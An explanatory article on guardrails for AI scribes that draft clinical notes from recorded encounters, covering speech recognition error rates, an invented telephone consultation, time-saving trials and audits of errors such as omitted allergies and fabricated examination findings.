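# Guardrails for an AI agent that drafts clinical notes from spoken encounters

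## How a spoken encounter becomes a signed note

A documentation agent, also called an AI scribe, ambient scribe or ambient voice technology, is software that turns speech from a clinical encounter into a structured draft note. The clinician starts a recording and talks with the patient as usual. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, and a large language model (LLM, a program that generates text by predicting the next word) drafts a note from that text. The clinician then corrects and signs the note. Once signed, it enters the patient's medical record, where other clinicians and billing staff will rely on it.

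Clinicians were dictating to speech recognition software long before LLMs could write a note. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (2025), an editorial in a medical informatics journal, describes the change using a three-stage scheme from Coiera and colleagues. In the first stage, people write the notes using dictation and templates. In the second, software summarizes the conversation and a person works on the summary. In the third, the computer handles documentation alone and a person steps in only for exceptions. According to the editorial, health care is moving firmly into the second stage. This puts clinicians in an awkward position because they are responsible for text they didn't compose. That is why there is interest in guardrails, which are the rules, software limits, checks and working practices that keep the agent within its permitted job or catch its errors.

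### What a note is for

Other clinicians read a note to learn what the patient reported, what the last clinician thought and what should happen next. Billing staff take codes from it, and courts may treat it as evidence. Few of these readers were present at the encounter, so most of them cannot tell a plausible error from a fact.

Many notes follow the SOAP format, which the physician Larry Weed devised about fifty years ago. StatPearls (2024), a reference work for clinicians, describes its four parts:

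- Subjective: what the patient, or someone close to them, reports.
- Objective: what somebody observed or measured, such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results.
- Assessment: the clinician's reasoning from that evidence to a diagnosis, including the alternatives.
- Plan: tests, treatment, referrals and advice.

The heading a statement appears under is part of its meaning. In StatPearls' example, "stomach pain" is a symptom and belongs under Subjective, while tenderness when the clinician presses on the abdomen is a sign and belongs under Objective. A draft that lists a patient's complaint as a clinician's finding can therefore mislead even if every word is correct.

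The format also calls for more detail than people usually say aloud. The history conventionally opens with the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit, and each medicine should have a name, dose, route and frequency. If the dose wasn't mentioned, an LLM can fill in a likely one, whereas a human writer would leave a blank or look it up.

### Dictation and conversation

In dictation, one trained speaker, the clinician, composes the note aloud after deciding what matters, choosing the order and dropping the small talk, and may even speak the punctuation. A recorded conversation has none of this preparation. Several people speak, sometimes at once. They correct themselves, digress and answer questions with a grunt, and the facts for one section of the note may come up ten minutes apart.

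Skill at the first task does not carry over to the second. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number in a correct reference transcript. *MedASR* (Wu, Variani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google speech recogniser trained on more than 4,500 hours of medical audio, mostly physicians' dictation. In its basic configuration, its word error rate was between 5.4% and 9.9% on new dictations from four medical specialties. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) reports a rate of 42.8% for the same recogniser on 57 mock primary-care consultations, and 19.1% for Whisper base.en, a small general-purpose model, on the same audio.

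The dictation and consultation figures come from different recordings and scoring rules, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. The comparison with Whisper is more reliable. Behling scored only the doctor's channel, so the patient's voice is an unlikely cause of the errors. When Behling counted medical terms alone, the two systems scored almost the same, at 24.5% and 23.4%. The specialist system's extra errors were therefore mostly in ordinary talk, which includes words such as "no", "sorry" and "he".

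Speech recognisers are particularly weak on very short answers. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026), a review of 32 studies, reports that Google and Amazon systems misrecognised sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" in over 90% of cases, usually by deleting or distorting them. The reviewed studies date as far back as 2008, and current recognisers may well do better. When the error does occur, the transcript shows a question with no answer or the wrong one.

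### An invented consultation

The telephone call below is invented. It is short, and nothing in it is unusual.

| Line | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinician | What can I do for you today? |
| 2 | Patient | My ankles are puffy. They've been like it since last week. |
| 3 | Clinician | Have you got a blood pressure reading from home? |
| 4 | Patient | Yes, it's here. 152 over 94. |
| 5 | Clinician | Are you allergic to any medicines? |
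| 6 | Patient | *(inaudible)* |
| 7 | Patient's husband, in the background | I take warfarin. |
| 8 | Clinician | Right. Stop the amlodipine, start indapamide, no, sorry, ramipril 2.5 milligrams once a day. |
| 9 | Clinician | And I'd like a kidney blood test in two weeks. |

Amlodipine, indapamide and ramipril all lower blood pressure. Warfarin prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, so other clinicians need to know exactly who takes it. Amlodipine is a well-known cause of swollen ankles. Any doctor who reads the transcript will connect the two, and an LLM trained on medical text will have learned the same association, but nobody on the call says what is causing the swelling.

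| Matter | Correct note | Errors to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Swelling (Subjective) | Patient reports puffy ankles "since last week" | "Seven days of swelling"; "pitting oedema" |
| Blood pressure (Subjective or Objective) | Home reading of 152/94, which the patient read out | A reading that the clinician took |
| Allergies (Subjective or Objective) | Answer inaudible; clinician to confirm | "No known drug allergies" |
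| Warfarin | Absent, or recorded as the husband's medicine | Warfarin among the patient's medicines |
| Examination (Objective) | None; telephone call | Any physical finding |
| Cause (Assessment) | No cause stated | "Swelling due to amlodipine"; "heart failure" |
| Medicines (Plan) | Stop amlodipine; start ramipril 2.5 mg once a day | Indapamide started; a dose for the amlodipine |
| Blood test (Plan) | Kidney blood test in two weeks | A test already booked; a reason that nobody gave |

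Some of these errors can matter even though they look pedantic. "Since last week" could mean three days or ten, and a later reader working out whether the swelling followed a change of medicine would want to know which. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for an LLM judge, a second language model that looks for errors in a draft. The instructions count a duration the patient did not give, or a diagnosis the doctor was still considering, as grounds for flagging a note when it changes the clinical meaning.

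The Assessment is the hardest part to get right because the clinician never stated one. Even "high blood pressure" is an inference, because amlodipine also treats angina. Unless the template allows the field to stay empty, the agent can only fill it with its own conclusion. The opening line has the same problem on a smaller scale, since nobody mentions the patient's age and the word "husband" does not establish the patient's sex.

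### From the call to the record

Products differ in how they record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises buyers to ask whether the user starts the recording manually, how many microphones there are, and whether the product can capture relatives as well as the patient. On this call, the husband and the patient share a phone line.

Speech recognition then produces the transcript, and speaker identification (diarization) divides it by voice and labels each stretch. The meaning of line 7, "I take warfarin," depends entirely on that label. The husband takes warfarin, and no one on the call says that the patient does. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes a related error, in which a wrong label attributes the patient's report of a symptom to the clinician and so turns a complaint into a finding. In *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization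 On African-Accented English* (2025), every system made more labelling errors on clinical conversations than on general speech, partly because speakers took turns quickly and often talked over each other. Additional training narrowed the gap but did not close it.

*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transcription, which requires fidelity to what people said, from drafting a note, which requires judgement about what is relevant and what the writer can safely leave out. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) adds that relevant facts may be scattered through the encounter, whereas clinicians' notes tend to be short and dense. In the invented call, the only evidence that the patient takes amlodipine is the instruction to stop it, and the sentence containing the new prescription has a mistake in the middle.

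The LLM may receive more than the transcript. *Berta* (2026) describes an open-source scribe, developed with emergency physicians in Alberta, that drafts notes from templates for a full visit, a narrative or a handover. Other products add material from the patient's record. Each extra source can fill a gap, such as the dose of the amlodipine, but it can also bring in outdated information.

Some products automatically check the draft before the clinician sees it, for instance by comparing it with the transcript. Buyers can't assume that a product does this, because in the workflow O'Kane and colleagues describe, the LLM's draft goes directly to the clinician.

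The clinician then reviews the draft. NHS England tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve any output before further action, and *Berta*'s users edit the draft before they transfer it to the record. An omission is harder to notice than a wrong dose, which is visible in the draft, because the clinician has to remember what is missing. The draft becomes the signed note when the clinician signs it, often with an attestation that they have reviewed the note and take responsibility for it.

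One recording can also yield patient letters, referrals and clinical codes. Hyperscribe, an agent built into Canvas Medical's health record software, maps free text to standard code lists for diagnoses, medicines and clinical findings, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). If the husband's warfarin has been included in the note by mistake, it can reappear as a coded entry in the patient's medication list, with no mention of the husband. Later readers cannot always check the audio, because products vary in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate.

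### Four places for a guardrail

A guardrail can be part of the model's instructions, software permissions, automated checks or clinical working practice. If the model misbehaves, permissions still limit what it can do, checks and working practice help only as far as they detect the error, and instructions offer no protection.

Instructions are text that a developer gives the LLM along with the transcript, such as "do not add a diagnosis". They are easy to add and worth having, but they are only more input to the model, and nothing outside the model enforces them. NHS England warns that some models may put diagnoses or treatment recommendations into their output "unintentionally, or without prompt", and advises combining restrictive output formats with user oversight. Users can also weaken the instructions, because a product that accepts free-text requests may produce output its supplier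 never intended.

Software permissions determine what the agent's output can affect. If the agent's account lacks permission to change the medication list or sign a note, nothing the LLM generates can do either. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends that the receiving system check every request against its own policy rather than let the LLM decide what is allowed. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives the same advice.

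What permissions cannot do is make a sentence true. Hyperscribe shows the limit well. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that it converts speech into a bounded set of typed actions, such as "diagnose", "prescribe" and "lab order", and logs each stage for audit. That keeps the agent from inventing a new kind of action. It would not stop a prescription for indapamide, which is a perfectly well-formed entry and the wrong drug. (Whether an agent should prepare prescriptions at all is a separate question, partly a legal one.)

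Automated checks run outside the drafting model, so they run regardless of what it produces. What they catch depends on their design. A program that looks up each of the draft's drug names in the transcript would catch a drug that the model had made up, but it would pass both indapamide and the husband's warfarin, because both words occur in the call. An LLM judge might follow the correction in line 8, but it can also misread the line, as the drafting model did.

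Working practice covers what people do during and after the encounter. If the clinician had asked about allergies again and read the plan back ("so, stop the amlodipine, start ramipril"), two of the traps in this call would have become much less dangerous before any software processed it. This protection doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, but it does require the clinician to have enough time and attention, even on the thirtieth call of the day.

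Patient safety specialists have long ranked safeguards in a similar way. ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness* sets out a ranking from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. Forcing functions, which block a step until someone has met a condition, rank highest, followed by barriers and automation. Standard protocols, redundancy, alerts and checklists come in the middle, and policies, training and reminders to be more careful come last. The institute advises combining measures from different levels. It drew up the ranking for medication errors, but extending it to documentation agents is reasonable, since an instruction to an LLM looks much like a reminder to be careful.

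Clinician review is harder to rank. The institute puts independent double checks in its middle tier, as an example of redundancy, but the Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* lists double checks among the weaker actions. Review of an AI draft is also not very independent, because the clinician starts from the agent's wording. Software can strengthen the review by requiring part of it. In the invented call, it could lock the sign button until the clinician fills in the allergy answer that the recording missed.

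## How much time drafts save, and how much time that leaves for checking

Clinics buy documentation agents largely to save time, and every check by a person uses some of that time. How much checking a clinic can reasonably ask for therefore depends on how much time a draft saves. TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience* mentions claims of about an hour a day, but most measured savings are between 10 and 30 minutes.

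### The two randomised trials

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), by Paul Lukac and colleagues, reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that began in November 2024. Researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a competing product called Nabla, or write notes as usual. Physicians with Nabla reduced their time in notes by 9.5% compared with the usual-care group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). For DAX the reduction was 1.7%, with an interval running from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% increase, so the trial doesn't show that DAX saved time.

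UCLA Health's press release, *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, gives the same result in seconds. Nabla users took an average of 4 minutes 30 seconds per note before the trial and 3 minutes 49 seconds during it, a drop of 41 seconds. But the usual-care group also got faster, by 18 seconds, without new software. That leaves about 23 seconds a note attributable to Nabla, rather than the 41 that a study without a control group would have suggested.

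Those averages cover every note, but physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, each draft saved about 78 seconds. This estimate is crude because physicians chose when to switch the agent on. The difference between the two products is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reports Nabla 7.8% ahead of DAX, with an interval starting at 0.1%.

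The University of Wisconsin trial was smaller, with 66 practitioners, and used a product from Abridge. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, in random order. Three groups started six weeks apart. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that practitioners spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes, or about 22 minutes (interval 10 to 33 minutes). Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but this result depended on a few extreme observations. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that it lost statistical significance once the top 3% were removed. The saving on notes held up in a similar test.

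The figures for note-writing and after-hours work are easy to mix up. UW Health announced 30 minutes less documentation a day in *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, which matches the after-hours result. Rethinking Clinical Trials, in its summary of a talk by the investigators, separately lists 21 minutes for notes and 30 for after-hours work.

Heavier use is one likely reason for the larger saving in Wisconsin. Median use there was 71% of notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA.

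### The five-institution study

The largest study is observational. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published in JAMA in April 2026, compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic institutions. They used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change among adopters and subtracts the change among non-adopters over the same period. The raw averages for documentation time, in hours per eight hours of scheduled patient care, show how it works:

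| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 2.68 | 2.57 | −0.11 |
| Non-adopters | 2.55 | 2.66 | +0.11 |
| Difference | | | −0.22 (about 13 minutes) |

After adjusting for number of visits, calendar month and stable differences between clinicians, the saving was 16.0 minutes (interval 13.7 to 18.3), or about 10%. Half of the raw difference comes from non-adopters spending longer on their notes, while adopters' time fell by only about seven minutes. The seven-minute figure is probably too low, because the "after" period begins when the first clinician at each institution got a scribe, and some adopters were still waiting for theirs.

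Total time in the record fell by 13.4 minutes (9.1 to 17.7), less than documentation time did. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the time saved on other work in the record, such as answering patient messages, reviewing test results or checking notes for accuracy. After-hours work did not change significantly. Adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week (interval 0.17 to 0.81).

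All these time figures come from the record software's logs, which may not capture all documentation work. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan and Heng (2026) instead had trained observers time nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations. Documentation time fell by 48 seconds per consultation, from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes, but the total time per patient did not change significantly. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) found a larger saving of 72.6 seconds per encounter in a Stanford emergency department where use was voluntary.

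The time saved also depends on what the agent replaces. In a Toronto simulation, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers spent 69.1% less time on documentation than when they wrote notes by hand, a far larger saving than anyone has measured in a working clinic. By contrast, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, includes a pilot in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. A clinic that switches from human scribes may save money, but its clinicians could easily end up with more work.

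Pooling the studies doesn't settle whether AI saves documentation time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, estimates an average effect on documentation time of −0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from −1.10 to 0.61. That range includes both a large saving and a substantial increase.

### Volunteers and light users

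Nearly all of these clinicians wanted the tool. At four of the five institutions in the JAMA study they opted in, UCLA recruited through department emails and referrals from leadership, and the Wisconsin trial required willingness to use the software. Randomisation allows a fair comparison among volunteers, but it can't show how the tool would affect clinicians who didn't want it. They may save less time. *AI scribes save more time for high-documenting physicians*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports research from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in which physicians who had been slow at documentation saved the most time. If slow documenters are also more likely to volunteer, the average clinician will save less time than the studies suggest.

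Low use, by contrast, lowers the estimates. Rotenstein and colleagues counted everyone with access as an adopter, including people who hardly used the software. Only 577 of the 1,809 (32%) were known to use it for at least half of their notes, although the vendors could not supply usage data for another 452. The frequent users saved 27.3 minutes of documentation time per eight hours. Better training might not save everyone that much, because clinicians who get good drafts have more reason to keep using the agent, and part of the difference between frequent users and other adopters may be due to this selection.

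### Why burnout can improve more than the minutes

Clinicians often report much more relief than saving 16 minutes would seem to explain. In Wisconsin, the score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (interval 0.25 to 0.62), which Rethinking Clinical Trials describes as a 20% reduction in burnout. At UCLA, physicians in the DAX group had no clear saving in time, yet their task-load score fell by 39.9 points on a 400-point scale, compared with 31.7 for the Nabla group, which did save time.

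Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the JAMA study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the minutes saved are unlikely to account fully for the changes in burnout that earlier studies found. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from memory, even if it takes as long, and a clinician who isn't typing can look at the patient. In Singapore, the share of the consultation spent in eye contact rose from 69.6% to 77.1%. Themes from interviews with ten participants after the Wisconsin trial included lower mental load and more attention to the patient.

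Burnout scores may also improve because clinicians know they have been given the tool they asked for, and burnout is measured by questionnaire. The biggest improvements come from surveys taken before and after adoption. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which covers 263 clinicians in six health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports a fall from 52.6% to 30.7% after 84 days. By contrast, a pilot published in June 2026, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, found no significant change in burnout. The meta-analysis's prediction interval for burnout, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, includes no effect.

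Clinicians are poor judges of how much time drafts save. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) discusses the same UCSF research, in which 86.5% of 252 physicians believed they were spending less time on documentation, but this belief was not significantly associated with the change in the logs. In the June pilot, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic, while the logs showed that frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes. A clinic deciding whether it has time for another check should therefore measure the time rather than rely on a survey.

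### The checking budget

Suppose a clinician sees 20 patients in eight scheduled hours. The 16 minutes saved comes to 48 seconds a note. The logged time already includes the reading and correcting that clinicians now do in the record, so the 48 seconds is left after their current review. A new check that takes 30 seconds a note would use 10 of the 16 minutes. The table repeats this calculation for some of the groups in the JAMA study.

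| Group | Minutes saved per eight hours | Seconds per note | Minutes left after a 30-second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 16.0 | 48 | 6.0 |
| Frequent users (half of visits or more) | 27.3 | 82 | 17.3 |
| Primary care | 26.9 | 81 | 16.9 |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 | 38 | 2.5 |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 | 21 | −3.0 |

On these numbers, a surgeon would spend less time without the agent, but this depends on the assumption of 20 visits in eight hours. The clinicians in the study averaged fewer than 30 visits a week, and many academic clinics book longer appointments. With 12 visits in eight hours, a surgeon would have 80 seconds to check each note, and with 30 visits, 32 seconds.

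The table's figures are also based on the agent drafting every note. If it drafts only ten of the 20 and the whole saving comes from those ten, each draft saves 96 seconds and the new check takes five minutes in total instead of ten. The saving per draft is larger in the UCSF figures. Documentation time there fell by about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for every ten-percentage-point rise in use. Over eight hours and 20 notes, that is four minutes saved for two more drafted notes, or two minutes a draft.

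Even a two-minute saving would not leave enough time to read a draft twice. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 400-word note takes 100 seconds to read once, and comparing it with the transcript would take considerably longer. Drafts may also be longer than the notes they replace. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study that found both longer notes and a modest saving in time. If clinicians now skim their drafts, part of the measured saving comes from skipping review they should already be doing.

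Checks therefore have to direct the clinician's attention to a few items. The daily cost is easy to estimate:

Cost = notes × flagged items per note × seconds per item

At ten seconds per item, a clinician needs ten minutes to review three flagged items in each of 20 notes. With one item per note, the review takes a little over three minutes. False alarms take up the clinician's time just as real errors do, so a check that flags too much can use up all the time available for checking without improving any notes.

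*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026) lists what clinicians must verify before signing: medicines, doses, allergies, negation (whether the patient has a symptom or denies it), laterality (left or right), and the assessment and plan. Flagging all of these in every note would be too much, but software could flag the entries where the recording was unclear or the speaker changed their mind. In the invented telephone call, these would be the inaudible allergy answer and the switch from indapamide to ramipril. The husband's warfarin should also be flagged if it appears in the draft.

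### The case for an agent that saves no time

The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports an editorial that accompanied the JAMA study. In it, researchers at the US health organisation Kaiser Permanente argue that what matters now is whether clinicians use the saved time in ways that improve patients' outcomes, rather than how many minutes they save. They say health systems will waste the benefit if they simply fill the time with more visits. Patients seem to notice the extra attention. Of 39 patients Tan and Heng surveyed, 27 agreed that their physician had focused on them more. If an agent produces better notes and lets the clinician listen properly, a clinic could sensibly buy it even if it saved no time, and use all the time it did save for checking.

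This is a reasonable position, but checking still takes time. If it takes longer than the draft saves, the difference has to come out of the consultation or the clinician's evening. The clinicians who describe relief were also using products without the extra check, and they might not feel it if the check were tedious. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" with both products, so the quality of the note also depends partly on the checking.

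Haimovich and Fazel advise against automatically turning saved time into appointments before a clinic knows the effect on workload and safety. Clinics that follow this advice could schedule some of the saved time as protected review time. Clinics that book more patients instead will have more notes to check and less time for each.

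## What goes wrong in drafted notes, and how often

A clinician with less than a minute to spare for each note has to know where to look. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, sort the errors in drafts into four types. The invented telephone call could produce all of them:

- Omission: the draft leaves out information it should contain, such as the kidney blood test.
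- Addition: the draft contains something that nobody on the call mentioned, such as "pitting oedema".
- Wrong output: the draft covers something from the call but gets it wrong, for instance by starting indapamide instead of ramipril.
- Irrelevant or misplaced text: the statement is correct but doesn't belong where it is, such as the blood test appearing among the patient's symptoms.

Additions and most wrong outputs are unsupported claims because the transcript doesn't support them. Estimates of how often each type of error occurs vary widely, partly because auditors count errors differently.

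### A census of three commercial products

The most detailed count is in *One note in three*, by Fox, Markham and colleagues (August 2026). They ran 142 consultations through three commercial products, which they call Scribes A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient. UK clinicians talked to actors in 57, another 45 were simulated US outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40, planting traps in 30 of those. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcript and produced two notes per consultation, one from each of two templates.

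An LLM, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, searched every note twelve times, looking for one known kind of error on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to take further. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute those 5,898. Both had the full note and transcript, and both were instructed to reject a proposed error if rejecting it was at all defensible. When they disagreed, a third model decided. After this review, 618 of the 5,898 proposed errors remained.

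The 618 surviving findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The same mistake could turn up in several passes, so 618 overstates the number of separate errors, which Fox and colleagues put at about 265. The duplicates don't affect the 31.3% figure.

None of the products had access to a patient record, so they had no reliable source for a name or sex missing from the recording. Excluding invented identities lowers the rate to 27.3%, and also excluding invented dates lowers it to 24.8% (20.8% to 29.0%). A product connected to the record might do better or worse than that, because the record would also affect the rest of the note.

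The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for notes from the UK consultations, 28.3% for the US ones and about 17% for those the researchers wrote, so the traps planted in that last group did not push up the overall figure. By product, the rates were 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking. One reason not to is that Scribe A did not have to recognise any speech.

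### The main classes of error

Fox and colleagues sorted the surviving errors into 17 groups by similarity. The table shows the five largest groups and three smaller ones that matter for guardrail design. "Findings" includes duplicates.

| Error | Findings | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 |
| Working diagnosis missing | 53 | 22 |
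| Vague timing turned into a calendar date | 44 | 17 |
| Examination findings from a remote consultation | 42 | 10 |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 |
| Alternatives recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 |

Some notes left out the patient's answer about allergies, even while recording a new prescription. Others changed the treatment. One clinician advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but Scribe B's note listed 500 mg, half the maximum single dose. Scribe C turned Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, into the antihistamine cetirizine. The most alarming case resembles line 6 of the invented call. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the allergy question, and Scribe B's note listed an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a later clinician could withhold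 it because of this unsupported entry.

Invented identities are easier to spot. One note described a man who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman", and another named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, when the patient's name was inaudible. Connecting the product to the patient record would prevent most of these errors, but it could still fill other gaps in the recording with specific details, as happened with the aspirin allergy.

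The missing diagnoses all came from Scribe A and occurred with both of its templates, which suggests that the product's format is the cause. In one case the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the resulting advice and no diagnosis. In the invented call the clinician never gives a cause for the swelling, so the Assessment should stay empty. A rule that bars all diagnoses would handle that call correctly but would also keep the clinician's diagnosis out of the gastroenteritis note.

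An exact date looks carefully recorded, so readers can easily miss an error in it. One patient's pain "started yesterday", and Scribe C's note gave the date as August 9, 2026, apparently calculated from the day the researchers played the recording. A product that knows the date of the visit can reasonably do this conversion. Another patient's symptoms began "last December", and Scribe C added the year 2025, which is harder to defend because it didn't fit the patient's stated age. The reviewing models rated only two of the 44 findings about calendar dates as highly important.

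Scribes B and C both documented physical findings from telephone consultations. In one, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet Scribe C's note included a physical examination section describing the rash. Other errors involved measurements. One patient said they had taken their temperature at home and it was 37, but Scribe C listed it among the observed vital signs as 13.7°C. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the other consultations were remote, so they can't say how often a product documents a telephone consultation correctly.

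All three products recorded plans as completed actions. A clinician wanted an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) if reception could find a slot, but Scribe C's note recorded it as performed in clinic that day. A later reader might assume that someone had seen the result. In another consultation, a choice between two antibiotics was recorded as two prescriptions.

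The retracted treatment was a thumb splint. The clinician proposed it, immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace, but Scribe A's note read "Thumb spica applied". The switch from indapamide to ramipril in the invented call could lead to the same error. Fox and colleagues could not fit the error into any class from the published schemes, because the words were in the transcript and nobody had denied anything. All 11 findings come from one consultation and amount to about two separate errors by two products, so they show that the mistake happens but not how often.

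In several smaller groups of errors, a wrong detail changes the meaning of a sentence. Scribe C recorded that a patient's mother had breast cancer, when it was the grandmother, and that another patient denied knee swelling, when the patient had described the knees as inflamed. Scribe A listed sudden weight gain as a reason to book a routine appointment instead of a reason to seek urgent help.

Products often made the same broad type of error on the same consultation, with at least two doing so in 45 instances. Switching vendors may therefore change how often these errors occur without eliminating any type.

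Of the 617 findings with a severity grade, 476 were in the highest category, for errors that could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. The earlier stages had already removed most of the minor errors, so this proportion doesn't apply to scribe errors as a whole.

### Why the rate depends on the reviewer

Fox and colleagues also tested how much the error count depended on their instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 again review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same, but the new instruction was to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. They call this instruction lenient because it sets a lower bar for keeping a proposed error, though this means the notes are held to a much stricter standard.

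| Reviewer | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes look fairly good or almost uniformly bad depending on a few sentences in the reviewer's instructions. The choice of model matters too. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The lenient review kept every error the panel had upheld and added 889 more, so the two standards set different thresholds rather than identifying separate sets of errors.

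The evidence is thin, but it suggests that clinicians would draw a line closer to the lenient instruction. A physician who was also an author of the study reviewed 21 of the surviving errors without knowing the panel's verdicts and agreed with 20. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. The two also reviewed 13 proposed errors that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and judged all of them genuine.

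Those checks covered only 33 of the 618 findings. The clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, but none were deliberately false, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever they read. Fox and colleagues also work for a company that builds evaluation tools, although they didn't use its products in the study and they published their prompts and verdicts. The 31.3% is best treated as the low end of a range because it omits errors that the first model never proposed, as well as the 7,780 proposals that the same model rated unimportant and that nobody has audited.

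Strict review rejects a larger share of proposed errors in some classes than in others. The panel upheld 32.2% of proposed errors in doses and measured values and 24.6% of proposed fabrications, but only 6.1% of proposed omissions and 4.5% of proposed cases of plans recorded as done. A reviewer can check a disputed dose against the transcript, but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. Under these instructions, reviewers resolved doubt in the note's favour.

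Repetition within notes makes omissions even harder to count. When GPT-5.5, one of the two models on the panel, reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions again, it attributed ten of the rejections to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. A clinician who looks for an allergy under "Allergies" may miss it in the fourth sentence of the history. The verdict on misplaced text changed even more with the instruction. The panel upheld 4.3% of these errors in the sample, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%.

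Vendors' error rates also depend on how the notes are reviewed. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor study by Bergman and colleagues in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. They also cite Vachhani and colleagues, who cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inference as supported. A buyer can learn very little from a 6% error rate without seeing the instructions used for the review.

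### Omissions in the other audits

Omissions made up 23.1% of the surviving errors in the census, but Biro and colleagues found far higher shares in two other commercial products. They turned 11 real outpatient encounters into scripts, with medical residents reading the physician's part aloud and a researcher playing the patient. Two residents read each script for each product, producing 44 draft notes. The residents then checked the notes and found 127 errors across 31 of them (70%).

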